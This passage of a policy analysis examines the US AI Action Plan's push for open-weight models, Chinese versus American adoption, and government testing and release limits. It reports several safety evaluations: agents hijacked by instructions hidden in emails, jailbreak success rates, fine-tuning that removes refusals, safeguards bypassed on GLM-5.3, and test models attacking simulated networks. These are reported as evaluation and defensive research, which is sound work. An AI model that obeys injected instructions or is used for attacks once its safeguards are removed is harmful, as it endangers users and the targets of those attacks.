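The plan does not define "American values". The political slant of a model's answers comes partly from its training data and partly from later training in how to answer. A developer in China has to satisfy Chinese censors at both stages.

Modifying a model usually leaves these traits in place. If an insurer fine-tunes a Chinese model on claims forms, the model's answers about Taiwan will probably stay much the same, because nothing in the forms concerns Taiwan. The House committee similarly says that a model can appear in other products under a new name and retain its original training.

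But anyone can change the answers by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A foreign government could retrain an American model in the opposite direction just as easily. An open model's values are therefore only a default, and they matter most when users ask political or historical questions and nobody has checked the answers. They matter much less in a coding tool, where a security flaw would be more serious than a slanted account of history.

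Lambert, writing for Interconnects, expected arguments about American values to get mixed up with the dispute over "woke AI". He wanted American models to win by being better at useful tasks. That seems the sounder aim, since few developers choose a model for its politics.

### Why companies might not publish

Lambert said there are few American open models because releasing them has little business value. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a free copy of the best one would compete with their main product. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips, and free models give people a reason to buy or rent them.

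Chinese developers face the same problem but have had more help with it. The House committee reports that leading developers sustain heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Private investors who expect rapid growth may also be willing to fund free releases for some time. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

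### American and Chinese models compared

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face downloads. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, within days of the plan's publication.

| Measure | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 | 177 million | 97 million |
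| Total downloads by March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion |
| Leading family's total, September 2025 | 323.7 million (Llama) | 325.4 million (Qwen) |
| Leading family's total, March 2026 | 476.0 million (Llama) | 942.1 million (Qwen) |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% (Llama) | 69% (Qwen) |

Use has changed even more sharply. Among the ten most-used open models each month on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to run many models, the Chinese share of use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, open or closed, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

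These measures are rough. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. A bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one download to the count. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they may not be typical of large companies.

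The totals also obscure American models' lead in some size classes. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes, and on 23 May 2026 an American model had the most downloads in four of them. Two of these were old Llama models and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next model in its class. Qwen led the two smallest classes, and DeepSeek's R1 led the largest.

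American open models had fallen behind Chinese ones in capability before Trump took office. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. This gap was smaller than the one in downloads. Lambert and Brand explain that a slight advantage in quality can produce a large advantage in use, because people tend to pick the best model available.

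The United States had not caught up with China in open-weight models by the autumn of 2026. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) said in September that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The best closed models were still American. A month later, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) called Chinese labs the "global default" for open weights.

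### The main American releases

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, within two weeks of the plan. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. The plan is unlikely to have prompted the release. TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025) shows that Lambert was already discussing the expected release on 9 July, and OpenAI must have trained the models well before the White House finished its text.

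Nvidia's Nemotron series also predates the plan. Nvidia published a technical report on a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 2024, and has since released more of its training data and used more permissive licences. Nemotron 3 Super, launched in early 2026, had about 19 times as many downloads after two weeks as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same point after its launch.

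The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes everything needed to study its OLMo models, including the training data. It released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, in late 2025. *Reinvigorating AI research in the U.S. by building leading, open models*, a memo by Lambert's campaign group, The ATOM Project, calls the reasoning version the best fully open model of its kind. Lambert has an interest in that judgment because he worked on these models, but few other groups were trying to build a fully open model of that size.

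Adoption is still modest. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, users downloaded Nvidia's models 30.7 million times, Ai2's 14.8 million times and IBM's, which include the Granite series, 8.6 million times. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

The position of Meta, the country's best-known publisher of open models, changed the most. Its Llama models were the standard choice for researchers in 2023 and 2024, and the ATOM memo describes Meta as the only American competitor against five Chinese ones. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Although the plan supported open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote a week after its release that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

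Meta has since returned at least partly to open weights. In July 2026 it signed a letter defending them with Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 others (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed later, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Meta has also released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device, which is useful but much less ambitious than the 405-billion-parameter Llama of 2024. The startup Thinking Machines has also published an open model, Inkling.

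It is hard to identify an American model that exists because of the plan. The 2025 releases were already under way when it was published, and companies had their own good reasons for the later ones, mainly the success of Qwen and DeepSeek. The plan may have helped by reassuring executives that the White House would not attack them for publishing weights.

### Proposals to fund American models

The federal government has come closest to commissioning open models with its award to Ai2. In August 2025, three weeks after the plan, NSF announced that it would contribute $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year Ai2 project to build fully open models for science. Ai2 had asked the White House in March to fund a "truly open ecosystem of innovation" (Ai2, 2025). But NSF usually takes many months to review a project of this size, so it had probably nearly finished choosing Ai2 before the plan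 came out. The plan made the award easier to promote and may have helped protect it from budget cuts.

The award is large for academic AI but small for a company. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, about the median on-demand price in October 2025, would cost $175 million. At that rate, the whole $152 million would last about ten months, with nothing left for salaries. But the 810,000 chip-hours needed for the final training run of a 32-billion-parameter model would cost only about $1.6 million. Ai2 can build a series of good research models with this money, but it probably cannot keep up with Alibaba.

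Lambert chose 10,000 chips as the starting point for a much bigger effort, which he had begun as the American DeepSeek Project and relaunched on 4 August 2025 as ATOM (American Truly Open Models). ATOM's memo calls for several American labs, each with at least 10,000 leading chips, to publish models of 100 to 600 billion parameters or more, along with smaller versions. It estimates that each lab would need 50 to a few hundred people.

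A final training run needs far fewer than 10,000 chips. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of about $5 million for its V3 model covers little more than that run. The memo calls the figure misleading because developing a model takes many experiments first. With 10,000 chips, a lab could run those experiments while it trained the main model. Lambert put the cost of access to that many chips at $100 million or more, according to Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post report. Renting chips for three such labs would cost about $525 million a year at the October 2025 price.

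The campaign attracted well-known supporters, including the chief executives of Hugging Face and Ai2, but Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* describes it as a community movement, not an attempt to raise money or start an organisation. In July 2025 Lambert gave himself about 18 months, until January 2027, to finish the original project. By November 2025 the memo listed roughly as many American open-model labs as Chinese ones, about 20, though many of the American labs published smaller models under stricter licences. The US had made progress towards having several open-model labs, but not towards making them leaders.

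In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, called for the United States to develop more open models. Its statement calls for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" from industry, universities and government. The Open Source Initiative, which helped to write the statement, endorsed it in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). The endorsement names no sum, agency or programme, so it mostly repeats the plan's aim and does little to supply the means that the plan lacks.

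Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promotion could help good American models find users, but developers would still have to train those models.

There are reasonable arguments against federal funding. Officials may choose the wrong lab, and Nvidia already spends its own money on open models. Leading models are also overtaken within months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had a successor by September. A single grant would therefore achieve the plan's aim only briefly, and the government would have to keep paying or find developers with a lasting reason to publish. Still, doing nothing is hard to defend if the aim is as important as the plan suggests.

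### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In its section on free speech and American values, the plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) research frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship. CAISI's remit also covers security flaws and foreign influence in such models.

NIST published the first result, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, of which only gpt-oss was open. CAISI has since published several more evaluations, and the table compares three of them.

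| | DeepSeek models, 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark | Similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks | Not reported |
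| Resistance to hijacking | 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Not reported | Better than other open models, worse than American closed ones |
| Party narratives | Four times as many as American models | Not reported | Not reported |

An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them. In the 2025 tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details in a simulated workplace. When CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

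The later evaluations combine many benchmarks into one score. CAISI (2026) assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and calculates the chance that the model solves the task as 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). It estimates these values from the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

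A single score does not show how much performance varied between benchmarks. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI has the better argument because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and a developer cannot train on private questions, although outsiders cannot check those questions either.

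The comparisons also favour American models in some ways. For the GLM-5.2 capability tests, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, which the public cannot do. For the safety tests, it switched them back on but ran the Chinese models without any added filters. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, since the first measures what a model can do and the second imitates a company running its own copy, though a careful company would add its own filters.

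The censorship findings are the least substantial, although they are what the plan called for. NIST's summary gives a four-to-one ratio but not the underlying rates, so even the higher rate could be small. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which made it harder to see the work as neutral measurement.

CAISI, the government's own AI testing body, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. By that assessment, America probably did not have the leading open model 11 months after the plan set that goal.

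### The House chairs' report

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, reached a similar conclusion on 20 November 2026. They had been investigating since April how American companies use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also examined whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Their report concludes that American developers offer no open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on both cost and capability.

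The investigation centred on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairs also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.

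The report compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American phone networks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can run an open model without any connection to its maker, and the chairs themselves write that replacing one can take months rather than years. Their argument that modified and renamed copies are hard to trace is more convincing.

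The example of South Korea supports an argument about the risks of open weights, not about who makes them. An attacker breached several large financial institutions there in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A capable American open model could have served the attacker just as well.

The 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an American open-weight initiative. The chairs want developers of open models to have access to federal computing, and they want agencies to use those developers' products. Both steps would fill gaps in the Action Plan.

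Two days before the report appeared, Reuters wrote that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule could embarrass some companies into switching, but for many of them the alternative would be a closed American service.

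## The absence of a capability limit on release

If an American developer built the leading open model the plan aims for, anyone in the world could download one of the most capable AI systems in existence. The plan does not bar developers from releasing the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities, and it has no compute threshold like the one in Executive Order 14110. It also does not ask developers to release powerful models in stages or to test them before publishing the weights. The administration did not set up a framework for testing before release until 2026.

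### The nearest provisions

In the text at AGORA, the plan's section on national security warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

That phrase makes the tests voluntary. A developer could have CAISI test a model before release, after release or not at all. The recommendation sets no pass mark and attaches no consequence to a bad result. It also does not distinguish between models that a developer will host and models that it will publish, although the timing of a test matters far more for published models because nobody can withdraw them.

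The plan leaves the decision to release an open model to its developer. If CAISI found, a week before a planned release, that a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, officials could warn the developer, and a large American company would probably listen. But the plan gives CAISI no power to stop a company that goes ahead anyway.

The plan's reason for the evaluations partly explains this gap. The plan describes the risks in American frontier models as likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Officials learn from such tests what to prepare for, even if the government never intervenes in a release.

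The biosecurity provisions apply at a later point. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone trying to build a pathogen might need to do the same. The plan recommends that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on voluntary attestation. OSTP would also bring suppliers together to share data on suspicious customers.

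Screening orders has a large advantage over a capability limit because it works equally well whether the buyer got help from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. Its coverage is incomplete, because a private buyer without federal funding could still look for a supplier that does not screen. It also has no equivalent for cyberattacks, which require no physical order. For those, the plan offers better sharing of threat information and more use of AI by defenders.

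### NTIA's procedure

In 2024, NTIA showed that a government could allow open release without ruling out future limits. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring open models while preparing to act, and simply accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, and warned that a ban would also prevent people from gathering better evidence.

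NTIA's *Recommendations* sets out a three-step procedure, called collect, evaluate and act. To collect evidence, officials would list risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. They would also fund research, test leading closed models and decide which open models should be tested before release, with public results where possible.

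To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate the marginal risk, meaning the danger that open models add beyond what people can already do with other tools. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones. NTIA considered the runway very important because a restriction works best before anyone has published a model with the capability.

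The government would consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could require a licence before release, allow public access only to hosted models, or order the websites that distribute models to withhold certain weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control access to dangerous materials or better protect likely targets.

For biological weapons, for example, officials might measure how much better novices plan laboratory work with a closed model than other novices do with only a search engine. If the improvement crossed the threshold, officials could expect open models to offer similar help within months, and would have that time to tighten DNA screening or require tests of the next open releases.

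The table compares this procedure with the Action Plan.

| NTIA's proposal in 2024 | In the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as an early sign of what open ones will do | Partly kept, through CAISI's voluntary evaluations |
| Compare open and closed models over time | No such task, though CAISI is to compare American and adversary systems |
| Set criteria for testing models before release of their weights | Absent |
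| Set thresholds and possible responses for each risk | Absent |
| Hire technical, social and legal experts | Kept for AI researchers |
| Restrict dangerous materials where that works better | Kept, through DNA screening |
| Preserve the option of restricting weights | Not mentioned |

The plan kept much of NTIA's evidence gathering but not the steps for turning that evidence into a decision. NTIA admitted in its 2024 report that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and it did not examine in detail which laws would allow a restriction. But developers could learn from the report that evidence of serious enough risk could lead to limits, and roughly how officials would decide whether to impose them.

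### The length of the runway

Several organisations have since estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), paired open and closed models that did about equally well on hacking tasks, then compared their release dates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, which also has an index of general capability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

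| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
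| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | About 6 months |

The warning time for any one model can be shorter than these figures suggest. Raschka's three-month gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro is measured on 3 December, but the gap was only 64 days when the developer published the weights on 4 November. The CFTC took about that long just to collect comments on compute futures. However, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government that tested closed models before their launch would get more warning.

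A gap of a few months weakens the case for a ceiling, because a dangerous capability would probably reach the public soon anyway, but those months can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of security specialists access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If all the leading developers had published such a model's weights at once, defenders would have had no head start.

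### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

The most common argument for free release is that a new open model adds little to what attackers can already use. OpenAI tested this claim in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could modify gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

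*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not build a similar model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at hacking, or at biology with a web browser.

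The biology version did better than the original, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one measure and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was too.

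Hacking practice made less difference. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. Every model they tested on simulated networks scored zero unless they gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more hacking training did not fix.

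This was a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, because attackers don't have to use the released version. An important limitation was that the researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so those models may have been more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the extra risk from gpt-oss may have been smaller than the comparison implied. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

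Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a deeper problem with the argument from marginal risk. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, while a series of releases makes open models highly dangerous. If ten successive releases each added four points to a biology score, the total would rise by 40 points without any single release looking decisive. Officials therefore need a fixed level to measure against as well as a comparison with existing models. OpenAI's own policy had such a level, but the plan does not ask any developer to adopt one.

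### Removing knowledge before release

Users can undo an open model's safety training, so some researchers have tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed biology documents that could help with weapons. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small AI model to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training. The screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

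The filtered models did much worse on tests of the dangerous topics but no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps.

Such an attack would need little computing, since the researchers' own attempts each took about 17 hours on two chips. Good training material would be harder to get. The harmless substitute used in these experiments and the related tests cost more than $200,000, according to its creators, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

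Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A different safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The study also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to a model like Kimi K3.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores when they compared it with a similar model. Later work is more encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data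 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering out viral proteins tended to affect larger biological models more strongly than smaller ones, but it also calls the robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

These methods are most promising for biology, where dangerous work depends on specialised facts in a small share of documents. They are probably less useful against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, and a developer who removed those skills would release a poor coding model.

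### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI's reassuring results on hacking were soon out of date. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

The evaluators' main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. They estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. They gave each model a way into the network and a limit of 100 million tokens. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, to see how far a model could get in turning a flaw into a working attack.

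| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not reported | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target program | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

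Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and provided initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated test network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

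The result illustrates how hard it would be to define a ceiling. Kimi K3's one success would have barred its release under a rule against publishing any model that can complete this attack, but not under a rule that required success in most attempts. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten and passing as harmless. Evaluators would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At about $46 per run, AISI's estimate for a similar run with GLM-5.2, they would cost roughly $1,300, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

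Z.ai published the more capable GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who tested it for Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but an independent experiment supports it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out how to exploit flaws whose fixes Mozilla had made public but users had not yet received.

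Advocates of open release can reply that defenders need these tools too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. A hospital's security team can download such a model but is unlikely to be among the specialists a company selects for early access to a closed one. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

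Defenders do benefit from a release, but attackers can act on it sooner. An attacker with a new model needs only one target that has not installed a fix, while defenders have to repair every system they run. Giving defenders access some months before everyone else keeps most of the benefit and reduces this disadvantage. It does little for organisations that are slow to install fixes, which would remain at risk whenever the model came out.

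Monitoring for misuse also ends once a model is downloaded, and AISI points out that this loss is permanent. Attackers sometimes get past the safeguards on closed services, as Anthropic's partners found in June 2026, but the operators of those services can still respond.

### Which developers a ceiling would stop

An American capability limit would not have stopped the release of the Chinese models Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. In December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. A limit set at the level of the best Chinese model would not have affected any American release so far. A lower limit would have held back American developers while attackers downloaded the Chinese model instead. NTIA also thought any restriction's success would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to it.

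This is a good argument against a unilateral ceiling at present, but the plan's own aim could make it obsolete. If the United States produced the world's leading open model, it would be the first country to make that model's abilities available to everyone, and it would no longer be true that attackers already had something just as good. The same could happen if Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, which it has reportedly considered. A government that wants to lead in open models therefore needs a ceiling more than one whose developers are following others.

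Opponents of a ceiling also doubt that anyone can set it at the right level. Nathan Lambert recalled in Interconnects that the threshold in Biden's order had led to much discussion of the "general uselessness of compute thresholds". NTIA pointed out that the order's minimum number of parameters covered Meta's Llama 2 70B but not the later Llama 3 8B, although the smaller model did better on several tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters, so they also fall below the minimum.

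The objection is convincing against a ban based on size or compute alone. NTIA proposed using these measures only to select models for closer study, and basing decisions on the models' measured abilities. Ability tests can also be wrong, as the Kimi K3 result shows, but officials can reduce the errors by running more attempts and by testing versions of a model modified for misuse, as OpenAI did.

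Evidence from 2026 suggests that a broad ban on capable open weights would have harmed American developers a lot and achieved little. The case for NTIA's procedure is much stronger. The government could have required worst-case tests of the few American open models that might be more capable than anything already available, and decided in advance what result would justify delaying a release. The burden would have been small, and most developers would have been unaffected.

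### Liability and exports

The plan also does not specify who should pay if a modified open model causes harm. It mentions liability only when it recommends that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, review its earlier investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Suppose that a developer publishes a model, a second company removes its safeguards and reposts it, and a criminal uses the new copy to shut down a hospital. The criminal may be impossible to find, so the hospital might instead sue the second company, the website that distributed the copy or the original developer.

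Liability could act as a flexible limit on release. A developer who expected to pay for foreseeable misuse would have a reason to test the model first and keep an especially dangerous one private. But unlimited liability for everything others do with a model would probably drive universities and small companies out of open development, while companies beyond the reach of American courts would continue releasing models. A reasonable compromise would shield developers from liability if they carried out a serious worst-case test and acted on the result. Without a federal rule, courts may have to decide who is liable after harm has occurred.

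The plan recommends stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, but it does not mention controls on model weights. It also recommends joint controls with allies on "the AI tech stack", and elsewhere it includes models in that stack. An official could therefore argue that these joint controls cover weights, though this would be hard to reconcile with the plan's position that developers should decide whether to release their models.

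NTIA had named export law as one possible basis for restricting weights. For a closed model, the government can tell the company to refuse foreign users, much as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. But publicly posted weights can be downloaded from any country, so an export ban on them would in practice forbid the developer to publish them at all.

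## Government testing before release and its treatment of open models

The administration returned to the question of dangerous releases in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. Trump backed away from one draft after companies complained of overregulation, and signed a milder order two weeks later.

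### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

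The test determines which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies set a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official) and others. The model's size and training compute do not matter, so the order avoids the main weakness that critics saw in Biden's threshold. But the benchmarking is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

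The order is narrower than the plan's recommendation on evaluations, which also covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and put CAISI in the lead. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce. That role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

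A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Defense One (2026) describes the period as 30 days before public release, but under the order it ends with the release to partners. If the partners then had the model for another month, the public would get it about 60 days after the government did. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive early access to find and fix flaws in their systems.

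The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model could let the NSA test it, give selected defenders hosted access for a month, and then post the weights.

Developers can decline to take part. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, which includes posting weights. Agencies therefore cannot use this section as their authority for such requirements, but any powers they have under other laws are unaffected. Defense One overstates the clause when it reads it as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements.

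The administration used one of those powers within weeks by applying export controls to Anthropic. These controls forced the company to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Officials could put similar pressure on the developer of an open model before publication, but afterwards the developer would have no service to shut down.

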